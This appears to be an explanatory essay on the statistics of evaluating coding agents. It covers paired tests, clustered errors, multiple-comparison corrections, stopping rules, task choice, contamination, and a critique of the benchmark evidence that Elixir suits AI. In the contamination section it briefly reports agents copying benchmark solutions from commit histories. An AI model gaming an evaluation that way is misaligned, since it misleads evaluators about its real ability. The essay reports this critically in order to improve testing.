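These counts are for two tools whose results are independent. A tester can often use fewer runs by giving both tools the same tasks and comparing their scores on each one. Some tasks are hard for every tool, and taking the difference between the two scores on each task removes that shared difficulty.

Miller, who works at Anthropic, shows how much this paired comparison saves. Over $n$ tasks, the variance of the average difference is

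$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A) + \mathrm{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the tools' scores on a task. The covariance, the last term on top, is positive when the tools tend to do well on the same tasks. An unpaired analysis leaves that term out and so overstates the uncertainty. In Miller's example, scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, and pairing cuts the variance by a third. To get the same gain without pairing, a tester would need half as many tasks again.

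McNemar's test is the usual paired test for passes and failures. Suppose tools A and B each try the same 40 tasks once. Both pass 20, both fail 8, only A passes 9, and only B passes 3. The test uses only the 12 tasks on which they disagree. If the tools were equally good, each of these would be equally likely to favor A or B, and a split of 9 to 3 or more lopsided would occur about 15 percent of the time. A's 29 passes against B's 23 are therefore weak evidence that A is better. A split of 10 to 2 would have been significant at the 5 percent level, with a probability of about 4 percent. With fewer than six disagreements, no result can reach that level, because even a split of 5 to 0 has a probability of about 6 percent.

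Pairing works only if both tools get the same task. In one of Jarmak's experiments, one condition changed the code repository before the agent saw it and the other did not. Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid because the agents had started from different code, even though the tasks had the same names.

A significance test also doesn't remove the luck of a single run. Jarmak cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych, who compared one score from each of two identical systems and got a "significant" difference in up to 26 percent of comparisons. The tests correctly detected a difference between the two runs, even though the systems were the same.

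Miller's formula for the number of tasks includes both kinds of variation:

$$n = 7.84 \times \frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{\delta^2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of runs per task for each tool, $\sigma^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same task, and $\omega^2$ measures how much the true gap between the tools changes from task to task. More runs per task shrink only the $\sigma^2$ terms.

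In Miller's worked example, a test of 198 questions with one answer per question can detect a gap of 13.2 points. Ten answers per question lower that to 7.5 points. By the same formula, even unlimited answers would lower it only to about 6.6, so detecting a smaller gap takes more questions. Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 1,000 independent questions, even if the answers don't vary at all. The variances in these examples are invented but plausible, and real ones depend on the models and tasks.

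### Why repeats of one task don't add up

In Miller's example, the ten answers to each question are averaged into one score. Treating all 1,980 answers as separate results would make the estimate look far more precise than it is.

Suppose an agent tries two tasks ten times each, passing the first every time and failing the second every time. Its pass rate over the 20 runs is 50 percent. Treating the runs as independent gives a standard error of about 11 points, and a 95 percent confidence interval of 28 to 72 percent for the agent's pass rate on tasks in general. That interval is too narrow, because the tester has learned about only two tasks, and the other 18 runs just repeated the result of each task's first run.

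The standard correction is the clustered standard error. Results that belong together, such as repeated runs of one task, form a cluster. For each cluster, the tester adds up how far its results lie above or below the overall average, which gives a total $D$. With $n$ results in $m$ clusters,

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{\sqrt{D_1^2 + D_2^2 + \dots + D_m^2}}{n}$$

If the results in a cluster are unrelated, those above the average largely cancel out those below it, and the formula gives about the ordinary standard error. If they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation. In the two-task case, the totals are 5 and −5, and the standard error rises from 11 points to 35, the same as for two runs on two different tasks. (With so few clusters, the formula itself is only a rough guide.)

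Clusters also occur in large benchmarks. Miller reports that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and almost twice the ordinary one for a set of school mathematics problems that appears in several languages. Coding tasks from the same repository may also form clusters, since an agent that misunderstands the project is likely to fail several of them.

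With one task, there is only one cluster. Twenty passes out of twenty on the booking site show that the agent can probably build that site at least 83 percent of the time. Those runs can't be used to estimate how it would do on a payroll system, because a single task contains no information about how much tasks differ.

### Cheaper designs

Hundreds of runs are too expensive for checking every small change to an agent's instructions. In *DeltaSelect*, Conn (2026) looked for a cheaper method by finding the tasks that are most informative when an agent runs each one only once.

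Conn used DeepSWE's published results, which cover 113 tasks and 50 combinations of model and reasoning effort, with four runs of each task per combination. For every task, Conn drew one of the four runs at random for each combination and measured how well those single results correlated with the combinations' scores on the full benchmark. Conn repeated this 10,000 times and ranked the tasks by the correlation they exceeded in 95 percent of the draws. Only 22 tasks reached 0.5. For most of the others, a single run was weak evidence of how good an agent was overall.

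Conn also scored each task by the share of the new tests that the agent's code passed, instead of pass or fail, because an agent that passes 46 of 48 tests has done more than one that passes none. With pass-or-fail scoring, only 11 tasks would have reached 0.5. The tester goes down the ranking, takes each task that still fits the budget, and then uses the same tasks and scoring for every version of the agent.

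Conn illustrated the savings with two combinations whose full-benchmark scores differ by 20.3 points, Claude Opus 5 at medium effort and Gemini 3.6 Flash at high effort. The runs behind the two published scores cost $3,064. Conn calculated that one run each on the nine top-ranked tasks would be enough to show the difference and would cost $113.

Conn projected that figure from existing results and did not run the nine-task trial. Conn chose a pair with a large, known gap, and used the same data to pick and test the tasks, which probably makes the figure optimistic. Part of the saving comes from leaving out repeats and giving partial credit, since one run on every usable task would have cost $741. The paper doesn't compare the ranking with randomly chosen tasks at equal cost, so it's unclear how much the ranking adds.

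Conn then used eight of the tasks to improve a set of instructions for GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, running in Codex. The eight tasks cost $4.18 to run with the first version and $1.75 with the final one, which was cheaper on every task. If neither version were really cheaper, one or the other would come out cheaper on all eight tasks only 0.8 percent of the time (2 of 256 cases). The score rose from 36.5 to 42.4 percent, but Conn estimates that a change of that size would happen by chance about a third of the time. Eight runs of each version were therefore enough to show that the final version was cheaper, but too few to show whether it scored higher.

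A tester can also save runs by repeating only the baseline. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers ran each baseline three times to see how much its results varied by chance. They ran most of the proposed improvements only once and compared the effect with that variation. This is valid only if the improvement doesn't make the agent's results vary more, so they ran nine of the 24 improved set-ups three times to check. Cost per solved task usually varied more than plain cost, by up to 3.45 times, because it also depends on how many tasks the agent solves.

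### Picking a winner among many

Language comparisons usually cover more than two languages. Fifteen languages make 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 pairs. If a tester checked every pair at the 5 percent level and the languages were all equally good, about five pairs would still look different by chance.

A ranking produced by chance would also look convincing. Suppose an agent's true pass rate is 60 percent in each of the 15 languages, and a tester runs it ten times in each. On average, the agent would pass 8.5 of ten runs in its top-scoring language and 3.3 in its lowest. A post could then report 85 percent for one language and 33 percent for another, though the true rates are the same.

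In their first round, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared six harnesses on each of six hosted models, with three runs per pairing. On four of the models, the gap between the best and worst harness averages was about as large as the gap between the best and worst runs of a single harness. They calculate that six identical harnesses would have produced almost the same pattern.

Even when the winner really is better, its observed lead is usually too large. The option that comes first out of many tends to be both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next trial. Small trials make this worse because only an exaggerated lead can be statistically significant. With ten runs each of tools that pass 70 and 50 percent of the time, the observed gap has to be about 42 points to be significant. The true gap is 20 points, so any significant result in that trial shows a gap at least double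 the true one.

Zeng and colleagues measured this effect in agent evolution. In each round, the software kept a new version of the instructions if it scored higher than the current one in a single evaluation on Terminal-Bench tasks. By the end, the recorded scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they evaluated the same versions eight more times, the change ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2, so nearly all the recorded progress had been luck. Someone who tries ten prompts, keeps the best one and reports its winning score makes the same mistake. Running the winner again and reporting only the new results avoids it.

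Corrections for multiple comparisons limit the number of false differences. The simplest, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. With 105 pairs, a difference counts only if chance would produce one at least that large less than about 0.05 percent of the time. This keeps the risk of any false claim in the whole set to at most 5 percent, but it requires more runs. For two languages that pass 70 and 50 percent of the time, the number needed rises from about 90 to about 215 runs per language.

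Holm's method gives the same protection and never finds fewer real differences. The tester orders the results from strongest to weakest, tests the strongest against 5 percent divided by 105, the next against 5 percent divided by 104, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The looser Benjamini–Hochberg method is designed to keep false claims to 5 percent of the differences announced, on average, which suits a tester who wants leads to follow up.

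Chandrahas applied Holm's correction for multiple comparisons to all 36 pairs of nine models, using their published scores on a test of 14,042 general-knowledge questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, including the 0.8-point gap between the top two, were significant when tested alone but not after the correction. A paired test might have separated more of the models, but it requires question-by-question results, and Chandrahas had only total scores.

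The correction has to cover every comparison the tester made, including those that don't appear in the post. Conn tried nine revisions of the original instructions, so the 0.8 percent for the cost result has to be multiplied by nine, which gives about 7 percent, above the usual 5 percent limit. The saving is probably real anyway, because Conn reports the cost of several other revisions, and all of them cost far less than the original.

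Making fewer comparisons reduces the correction needed. A tester who says before starting that they will only test whether Elixir beats the other 14 languages has 14 comparisons to correct for instead of 105. Telling 70 percent from 50 percent then takes about 160 runs per language.

### Stopping when the result looks good

All these numbers apply only when the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. But people often make a few runs, look at the results and stop once the answer seems clear.

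Suppose two identical tools each pass half the time, and a tester keeps running both until one is two passes ahead. The lead changes at random and eventually reaches two, so this rule always produces a winner, after an average of eight runs of each tool. The tester's post will report the final score but probably won't mention the stopping rule.

The same thing happens with formal statistics. In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked the ranking 200 times as results came in, using standard methods with a stated error rate of 5 percent. In 30 to 51 percent of the simulations, at least one check showed a difference that did not exist. Each check adds another chance of a false result, and a tester who stops when the result seems decisive tends to stop when chance has exaggerated the difference. Armitage and colleagues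 calculated the size of this effect in 1969.

The simplest protection is to fix the number of runs in advance and ignore the score until the end. Khosravi and Huo offer a method for testers who want to check the score during the trial. The tester imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar and, before each task, bets a fixed share of the money on A doing better than B. The gambler wins the stake if only A passes, loses it if only B passes and keeps it if the tools tie. If A is no better than B, the money isn't expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The tester can therefore check after every task and announce that A is better as soon as the money reaches 20 dollars.

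This freedom requires some extra runs. A gambler who stakes half the money each time needs eight straight wins to pass 20 dollars, while a fixed-length trial that tests only whether A is better needs five. The full method averages over several stake sizes, because the best one depends on the unknown gap, and corrects for comparing many models at once. Khosravi and Huo found that it loses little power compared with standard methods if the tester looks only once, halfway through or later.

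*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes another approach, in which the tester stops once the estimate is precise enough. Unlike "stop when A is winning", this rule doesn't depend on which option is ahead. Both approaches need the tasks to come in random order, because several easy ones at the start could end the trial too soon. The precision rule can also go wrong if the model changes partway through, which users of a hosted model can't rule out.

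## Choosing the tasks

A tester with 100 runs of each tool could use them all on the booking site or give each run a different task. In Endoh's 600-run comparison of languages, every run built the same program, a simplified version of Git, which programmers use to track changes to code.

### Splitting the runs between tasks

The gap between two tools is not the same on every task. A may pass 80 percent of the time on one task where B passes 60 percent, and the two may be level on the next. Let $b$ be the standard deviation of this true gap from task to task. Let $w$ be the standard deviation of a single run on a given task. If a tester picks $T$ tasks at random from the kind of work they care about and runs each tool $R$ times on each task, the average gap has the squared standard error

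$$SE^2 = \frac{b^2}{T} + \frac{2w^2}{TR}$$

These are the two kinds of variation in Miller's formula for the number of tasks. The formula has a factor of 2 because both tools vary from run to run. Only adding tasks can shrink the $b^2$ part, while the $w^2$ part depends on the total number of runs of each tool, $TR$.

Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and $w$ is 0.4, which is the run-to-run variation of an agent that passes a task 80 percent of the time. These are four ways to spend 100 runs of each tool:

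| Tasks | Runs of each tool per task | Standard error | Gap detected 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.21 | 58 points |
| 5 | 20 | 0.11 | 30 points |
| 20 | 5 | 0.07 | 20 points |
| 100 | 1 | 0.06 | 17 points |

With one task, the standard error would stay at 0.2, or 20 points, even after a million runs. If A is better by 10 points on average and the gaps follow a bell curve across tasks, B is still better on about 31 percent of tasks. A tester who picks one task and measures it perfectly would therefore name the wrong tool about that often.

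By this formula, a new task is always worth at least as much as another run of an old one. But tasks cost effort, because someone has to find or write them, set up the software and prepare a way to judge the results. If preparing a task costs $c_t$ and one run costs $c_r$, the smallest standard error for a given budget comes from

$$R = \frac{w}{b}\sqrt{\frac{c_t}{c_r}}$$

With the values above, a tester should run each tool six times per task if preparing a task costs nine times as much as running it once. Two runs are enough if preparing a task costs no more than one run. With only one run per task, the tester can't separate $b$ from $w$, and so can't tell whether more tasks or more runs would help more.

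The $b^2$ term disappears when the tester doesn't want to generalize to other tasks. A team that needs only one flight-delay model can use all its runs on that task.

### How large the two parts are

The values of $b$ and $w$ above are illustrative. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variation by comparing many pairs of models question by question on real benchmarks, including MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about a thousand times. The uncertainty from the choice of questions was typically less than half the uncertainty from giving one answer per question. It was about a sixth for two versions of a model in training, tested on SWE-bench Verified. In the example above, it is about a third (0.2 against 0.57).

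These results show how much a tester can repeat tasks without losing much precision, not that repeating tasks is better than adding new ones. If $b$ is a sixth of the run noise instead of a third, 20 tasks run five times each give a standard error of 0.060, and 100 tasks run once give 0.057. A tester with 20 good tasks would then gain almost nothing by preparing 80 more. Running one task 100 times still gives a standard error of 0.11, nearly twice as large.

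Repeats are especially useful when both models get the same questions. Wang estimates that on HumanEval's 164 problems, a gap between two models has to be about 12 points to be significant if the tester takes one answer per problem and doesn't pair the models' results by problem. Either pairing the results or averaging several answers per problem lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

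Lowering the temperature makes repeated runs agree more, but the score then depends more on which questions the tester chose. On CRUXEval, a test of whether models understand short pieces of code, most of the variation came from differences between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from differences between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A model that would pass a question 60 percent of the time at a higher temperature tends to pass it nearly always or nearly never at a low one.

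A tester who wants to estimate $b$ from a trial has to allow for the run noise. The gaps observed on each task spread more widely than the true gaps, because each one comes from only a few runs. The correction is

$$b^2 \approx V - \frac{2w^2}{R}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the observed gaps. Suppose 20 tasks with five runs each give observed gaps with a standard deviation of 0.32, and $w$ is 0.4. Then $b^2$ is about 0.102 − 0.064 = 0.038, and $b$ is a little under 0.2. Without the correction, the tester would take 0.32 as the answer and overestimate how much the tools' ranking depends on the task. When Wang left out the correction on MATH500 with five answers per question, the estimates were off by about 70 percent even with 2,000 questions.

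Most informal trials probably have larger values of $b$, for two reasons. First, all of Wang's measurements compare language models, mostly ones with similar scores, and these models resemble each other because companies train them on similar data with similar methods. Two programming languages may differ in more uneven ways. Second, the tasks within one benchmark resemble each other. SWE-bench Verified consists of Python bug reports, so its spread is weak evidence of how a gap would change between a bug fix and a new mobile app.

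A single success is strong evidence when the task is hard enough. Wang points out that if a model solved an important open problem, nobody would object that the sample size was one, because the chance of success beforehand was close to zero. Building a booking site is not strong evidence in the same way, since many tools can do it.

### From short puzzles to whole programs

Claims about languages show how much the choice of task matters. A popular argument is that compact languages suit AI best, because a model that writes fewer tokens costs less and leaves more room for the rest of the project. Alderson's *Which programming languages are most token efficient*, a common source for this argument, used Rosetta Code, a website where volunteers have solved more than a thousand small programming tasks in many languages. Claude Code picked out tasks with solutions in all 19 chosen languages and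 counted the tokens in each solution with a copy of GPT-4's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

C solutions used 2.6 times as many tokens as those in Clojure, the most compact of the 19 languages. Dynamic languages, in which programmers don't have to declare what type of data each variable holds, generally used fewer tokens than static languages, in which they do. The exceptions were Haskell and F#, static languages whose compilers infer most types, which used nearly as few tokens as the most compact dynamic languages. Alderson later added J, a language for working with tables of numbers. Its solutions averaged 70 tokens, compared with 109 for Clojure.

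People, not agents, wrote the solutions in this comparison, and the count leaves out everything else an agent uses tokens for, such as reading files, running tests and fixing errors, which can matter more than the length of the final program. In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) ran agents on small problems in four languages. They found that agents kept writing programs in unfamiliar languages that didn't compile, and kept revising solutions that already passed.

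Task length also matters. A few lines that a language requires in every program can be a large share of a solution of about 100 tokens, but they are a tiny share of a program of several thousand lines. Alderson warned that the approach had many possible limits and biases and was not a scientific study, but people who repeat the 2.6 figure often leave out that warning.

*Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, a blog post about flawed benchmarks, reports that the results of the comparison did not carry over to larger jobs. In one experiment, agents had to write a complete decoder for Zstandard, a widely used compression format, from its official specification. They worked in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, had no internet access and did not see the tests. Agents attempted the task many times in each language, at the "medium" and "ultra" effort settings.

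At medium effort, results in dynamic languages were mostly cheaper and more correct than in static ones, apart from some obscure languages. Someone who tested only at that setting could have reported that the claim based on token counts was right. At ultra effort the picture was mixed. A couple of static languages did best, and the better results included more static than dynamic languages. The model, harness and task were the same, so whether the results supported the claim depended on the effort setting.

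Languages that few people use did badly, and assembly, which gives instructions to the processor almost directly, was much more expensive. J was not cheap either, even though it had the shortest solutions in Alderson's count. A plausible reason is that AI companies train their models more on popular languages, so the models make fewer mistakes in them.

The other experiment asked for a clone of Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. This time the programmer gave the agents one set of tests to work with and scored the results on a separate hidden set. Whether a language was statically or dynamically typed again had little to do with success or cost. Obscure languages generally did poorly again, but Clojure did much better than it had on Zstandard.

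Clojure did poorly on the Zstandard task because its ordinary function for converting a number to a byte gives an error for values from 128 to 255, which a decompression program handles constantly. Misusing this function caused test failures in 36 of 40 Clojure programs at medium effort and 5 of 40 at ultra. A tester who ran only the Zstandard task would have concluded, with high statistical confidence, that Clojure does badly with AI. More runs would have made that finding more precise but no more relevant to programs that don't handle raw bytes.

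The programmer doesn't claim that these experiments rank the languages. Coding agents set up most of the testing environment, and a minute of checking usually turned up another fault. The programmer had more than 100 faults fixed, counting each affected language separately, and expects that others remain. At ultra effort, many Zstandard programs were nearly perfect, which made it hard to tell the languages apart. The two tasks differ in size, subject and whether the agents saw tests, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one difference. A reader of a draft had predicted that static languages would gain an advantage as programs grew. Results from the larger Pandoc task didn't support that prediction, but the tasks differ in too many ways to rule it out.

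Two tasks are still enough to refute a universal claim. If dynamic languages were always better for AI, they would have been better on these two. A claim about averages is harder to refute, because a language could do badly on both tasks and well on most others. The programmer also suspects that popular claims about Elixir, Ruby and Clojure are wrong, but the two tasks support this only weakly.

For a third task, the programmer asked agents to implement the rules of *Guards of Atlantis II*, a complicated board game whose written rules are ambiguous. Agents scored about zero in every language, so the task could not show which language was better. A task that agents pass in every language has the same problem.

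### A clear win on other people's tasks

A large benchmark doesn't rely on one or two tasks, but its tasks may still not be the ones the reader cares about. For example, DeepSWE's 113 tasks come from 91 open-source projects in five languages, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-5.5 ranks well above Claude Opus 4.8 on this benchmark.

*Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* compares GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 task by task, with both at the "xhigh" effort setting. GPT-5.5 scored 67 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 54 percent. GPT-5.5 did better on 57 tasks, worse on 22, and the same on 34. By the reasoning of McNemar's test, if the models were equally good, a split at least this lopsided on the 79 tasks where they differed would occur only about once in 10,000 trials, so chance is not a reasonable explanation for the gap.

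The programmer who wrote the post mostly uses coding agents for Rust, but only four of the 79 tasks are in Rust. They involve canceling a running script in a JavaScript engine, sorting the results of a file-search tool, preserving structure in image files and saving the state of a crashed WebAssembly program. Only one of them even vaguely resembled anything the programmer had done in the past year. Four tasks are also too few to compare models on Rust alone, since one of two equally good models would win all four about one time in eight.

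If the gap between the two models is about the same in every language, the other 75 tasks are good evidence about Rust too, and the programmer is wrong to conclude that the score is meaningless for their own work. Four tasks are too few to check this. Using all 113 tasks gives a precise estimate of a gap that may not apply to the reader's work, but using only the relevant ones gives an estimate too vague to act on. How much weight to give the benchmark depends on how much the gap changes between kinds of work, which is $b$. There is some evidence that it changes a lot for these two models, since Lu and colleagues found Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 on the hardest FrontierCode tasks.

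The post also argues that the ranking is implausible because it doesn't match the experience of its author or of colleagues whose judgment the author trusts. This is weaker evidence than the argument about Rust, because such experience is a collection of informal trials, usually unscored, and can be wrong for all the same reasons. Its one advantage over the benchmark is that it comes from each person's own tasks, which are the right ones to test.

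### Tasks the model has already seen

A task can also give misleading results if the task or its solution was in the model's training data, a problem called contamination. The model may then pass without being able to solve similar tasks that are new to it.

To test for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 each task with its human-written fix and tests. GPT-5 then had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal details of the task from memory, while another model judged how much each answer revealed. In the strongest cases, OpenAI also made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away in its questions.

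All three models could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the correct class, method and new condition from a fragment of one bug report. Gemini reproduced another task's description and fix, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

Contamination also explains some impressive-looking passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of them required an `edit_only` parameter that the task description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but its questioning of the models shows only that they have some memory of the problems and does not measure how much this raises their scores.

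Informal trials are probably even more exposed to contamination, because people often ask for a to-do list, a Snake game or a weather page, and the internet is full of finished examples. The Rosetta Code tasks in Alderson's count have had public solutions for years. Contamination can also distort a comparison of languages, because a common exercise has many more published solutions in Python than in Elixir. Some of Python's advantage is real, since a model trained on a lot of Python will write better Python for its users. But the advantage from memorizing the answer to one exercise doesn't carry over to other work.

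An agent may find the answer to a task while it works, even if the task wasn't in its training data. Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The same thing can happen if a developer tests an agent on an old bug from their own project and leaves the fix in the commit history.

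Benchmark builders deal with contamination mainly by writing new tasks or dating old ones. The company Datacurve had the tasks for its DeepSWE benchmark written from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so no public fix exists in them. Epoch AI says this limits contamination. It can't rule it out, because models trained after a benchmark's publication may learn from the benchmark itself. LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, records when each problem came out, so a tester can use only those that appeared after a model's training data ends. To compare several models, a tester has to use problems newer than the latest of their cutoff dates, which may leave only a few.

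A developer with a private project can more easily find tasks that aren't in any model's training data. A bug found last week in code that was never public is very unlikely to be there.

### New projects and old ones

Informal trials usually begin in an empty folder, as the booking site did, because a new project needs no preparation and looks good in a screenshot. But much of programming is changing existing code, which requires an agent to find the right place, follow the project's conventions and avoid breaking other features. Trials that start from an empty folder don't test these skills, and a tool that is good at starting projects may be worse at them.

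There is some evidence that existing code affects how well agents do. On *Multi-SWE-bench*, success generally fell as projects grew in lines of code, number of files and mix of languages. It also fell when the human fix touched more files, and agents solved tasks with fixes of more than 600 tokens about half as often as those with fixes under 200. Several large Java projects were exceptions, with high success rates. These are correlations from early 2025 models, which are far weaker than today's, so their direction is more useful than their size.

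The same paper also reports that agents do best at fixing bugs, worse at adding features and worst at improving existing features, but its figures don't establish this. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one harness, the figures for Java were 18.0, 3.9 and 1.6 percent. Allowing for rounding, these add up to 23.4 percent, the agent's success rate on all Java tasks, so each figure is a percentage of all Java tasks, not of the tasks of its own type. If most of the Java tasks were bug fixes, the bug-fix figure would be the largest even if the agent were equally good at all three types.

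When a project goes on for months, an agent also has to work with the results of its own earlier decisions. A messy first version may pass every test but make the tenth change difficult. Researchers have begun to build benchmarks for this kind of work. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether agents can keep building on their own code, cites several others, including one on how agents' work degrades over repeated changes and one on chains of package upgrades. Few informal trials go beyond the first version, so they mostly show which tool or language does best at that stage.

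### How benchmarks choose their tasks

A score generalizes to the kinds of tasks it represents, so a good benchmark comes with a description of where its tasks came from. The description of SWE-bench Verified states that all its tasks come from 12 Python projects, so someone who maintains a Java payment system can see that the benchmark may not apply to them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that Epoch runs only the 484 of the 500 tasks that work on its computers.

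The list of sources is only part of the description, because the rules for choosing tasks also shape the result. *Multi-SWE-bench* documents five steps:

1. The researchers chose popular projects with more than 500 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub, at least six months of active maintenance and automated tests. They also required that the latest version build and run in a clean environment.
2. They collected proposed changes that the maintainers had accepted, that addressed a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests.
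3. They built a container for each change and discarded the changes they could not get to run.
4. They ran all of the project's tests on the old code, on the old code with the new tests, and on the fixed code with the new tests. A change stayed in only if at least one test went from failing to passing and none that had passed with the new tests failed after the fix. This left 2,456 tasks.
5. They hired 68 experienced programmers, two of whom independently reviewed each task for serious problems, a clear description and adequate tests. The final set has 1,632 tasks from 39 projects.

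These steps make the scoring more reliable, but they also exclude projects without tests, private code, software that is hard to install, and requests too vague for a reviewer to understand. The remaining tasks are clearly described changes to popular, well-tested open-source projects. An agent's score on these tasks may overstate how well it would do on a neglected internal system with no tests and a two-line request.

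The tasks in a single language can also come mostly from one project. In *Multi-SWE-bench*, 397 of the 428 Go tasks come from GitHub's command-line tool, 272 of the 356 JavaScript tasks come from the web framework Svelte, and 174 of the 224 TypeScript tasks come from a single library of interface components. A comparison of Go with JavaScript on this benchmark is therefore largely a comparison of one command-line tool with one web framework, and the tasks also differ in difficulty across languages. Treating the 397 tasks as independent samples of Go programming would give a confidence interval that is much too narrow, as it would with repeated runs of one task.

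SWE-bench's *Multilingual leaderboard* uses a more even mix, with 300 tasks from 42 projects in nine languages, but it has fewer tasks in each language. Most have 42 to 44, and C++ has 12. If an agent solves 6 of the 12 C++ tasks, the exact 95 percent interval for its success rate runs from 21 to 79 percent. If two languages have 43 different tasks each and pass rates near 50 percent, one run per task can reliably detect only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more.

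A person running a small trial can borrow the most useful part of these methods without building a benchmark. They can list the last 60 changes to their own project, note which ones they exclude and why, and draw 20 of the rest at random before running any tool. Drawing at random helps because people who pick tasks by hand tend to choose ones that are easy to describe or that they expect their favorite tool to handle well. The result then applies to recent changes in that project, and readers can judge how similar their own work is.

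## Comparing languages on tasks of equal difficulty

A tester who draws 20 tasks from a project can give the same 20 to every tool. Comparing languages is harder, because a bug in a Python project has no Elixir version. Unless someone recreates each task in every language, each language gets its own tasks, and its score depends on both how hard those tasks are and how well the agent writes the language.

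Suppose an agent is equally good at Python and Elixir, solving 90 percent of easy problems and 30 percent of hard ones in each. If 80 percent of the Elixir problems are easy and 80 percent of the Python problems are hard, the agent scores 78 percent in Elixir and 42 percent in Python. More problems from the same two sources would make both scores more precise without shrinking the gap.

### The case for Elixir

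José Valim, who created Elixir, made the best-known argument for using it with AI in *Why Elixir is the best language for AI* (Valim, 2026), a post that the software company Dashbit published in February 2026. The post starts from a study by the Chinese company Tencent, which tested more than 30 models on problems in 20 languages. Of the Elixir problems, 97.5 percent were solved by at least one model, the highest share for any language. Most of the models also did best in Elixir. Claude Opus 4, for example, solved 80.3 percent of the Elixir problems, 74.9 percent of those in C# and 72.5 percent of those in Kotlin.

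Valim gives several reasons. Data in Elixir is immutable, meaning code can't change a value after creating it. In many other languages, a function that updates a project record might also change the record of the project's manager, and you have to read the function to know. An Elixir function has to take in everything it needs and return everything it changes, so a model can understand one piece of code without loading the rest. Elixir programmers keep documentation separate from code comments, and their tests can run the examples in the documentation, so the examples that models learn from are likely to be correct. Elixir has also stayed on version 1 since reaching 1.0 in 2014, so ten-year-old code in the training data still works.

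Valim also argues that Elixir suits coding agents. The compiler reports most problems as warnings, so an agent can keep working and fix them later. A typical web application needs only the Phoenix framework and a database, so an agent has fewer parts to debug. The agent can also inspect each process in a running program. Valim acknowledges that there is no data for this part. In the Tencent study, each model had a single attempt and no harness, and for tools like Claude Code and Codex, Valim writes, "we don't have the receipts".

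These are reasonable hypotheses about why models might do well in Elixir. The evidence that they do well comes from the Tencent study, so the argument depends on how Tencent's researchers made the Elixir problems.

### How Elixir got its problems

*AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 3,920 problems, with between 184 and 200 per language. Language models did nearly all the writing. The model DeepSeek-V3 turned code from GitHub into self-contained programs and wrote test inputs for them. The researchers ran each program to get the expected outputs, and the model then wrote a matching problem description.

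For six languages, including Python and Java, the researchers based the problems on code in the same language. They had too little varied code for the other 14, so they translated problems into each from one of the six. They translated the 198 Elixir problems from Python problems they had not used elsewhere, so these are not Elixir versions of the 196 Python problems.

Next, they removed problems that a weaker model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved in all ten attempts, because these were too easy. This removed 25.1 percent of the Python problems.

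Such a filter removes more easy problems in languages the weaker model writes well. Suppose the model solves a certain kind of easy problem 99 percent of the time in Python but only 80 percent in Elixir, where it makes more mistakes. It would then pass all ten attempts on about 90 percent of the easy Python problems and about 11 percent of the easy Elixir ones. Most of the easy Elixir problems would stay in the benchmark, and a stronger model would solve nearly all of them.

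Chou and colleagues think something like this happened. The top models scored much better in less common languages than in popular ones. They say this is probably because the weaker model was poor at filtering out simple problems in languages it handled less well.

The scores partly fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4 scored 40.3 percent in Python and higher in all six languages whose problems came from Python, from 50.0 percent in Swift to 80.3 percent in Elixir. But it did worse in Rust than in C++, the source of the Rust problems, and worse in PHP than in JavaScript, the source of the PHP problems. The filter can't explain all the differences, and Elixir may have a real advantage too. The benchmark can't show how much of the 40-point gap between Elixir and Python comes from the language rather than the problems.

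Broken problems may also contribute. Six professional annotators checked problems in the six original languages and judged 87.6 percent of them valid overall but only 83.5 percent valid in Python. The most common fault was a description that left out something the tests required, such as the name of a function. The annotators did not check the translated languages, so the share of broken Elixir problems is unknown, but it can't be much above 2.5 percent because at least one model solved each of the other Elixir problems.

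For 36.7 percent of the Python problems, none of the more than 30 models found a solution. Python is one of the languages models are best at, so the language itself is unlikely to be the cause. The problems were more likely harder or faulty, which makes the 97.5 percent figure for Elixir weak evidence about Elixir itself.

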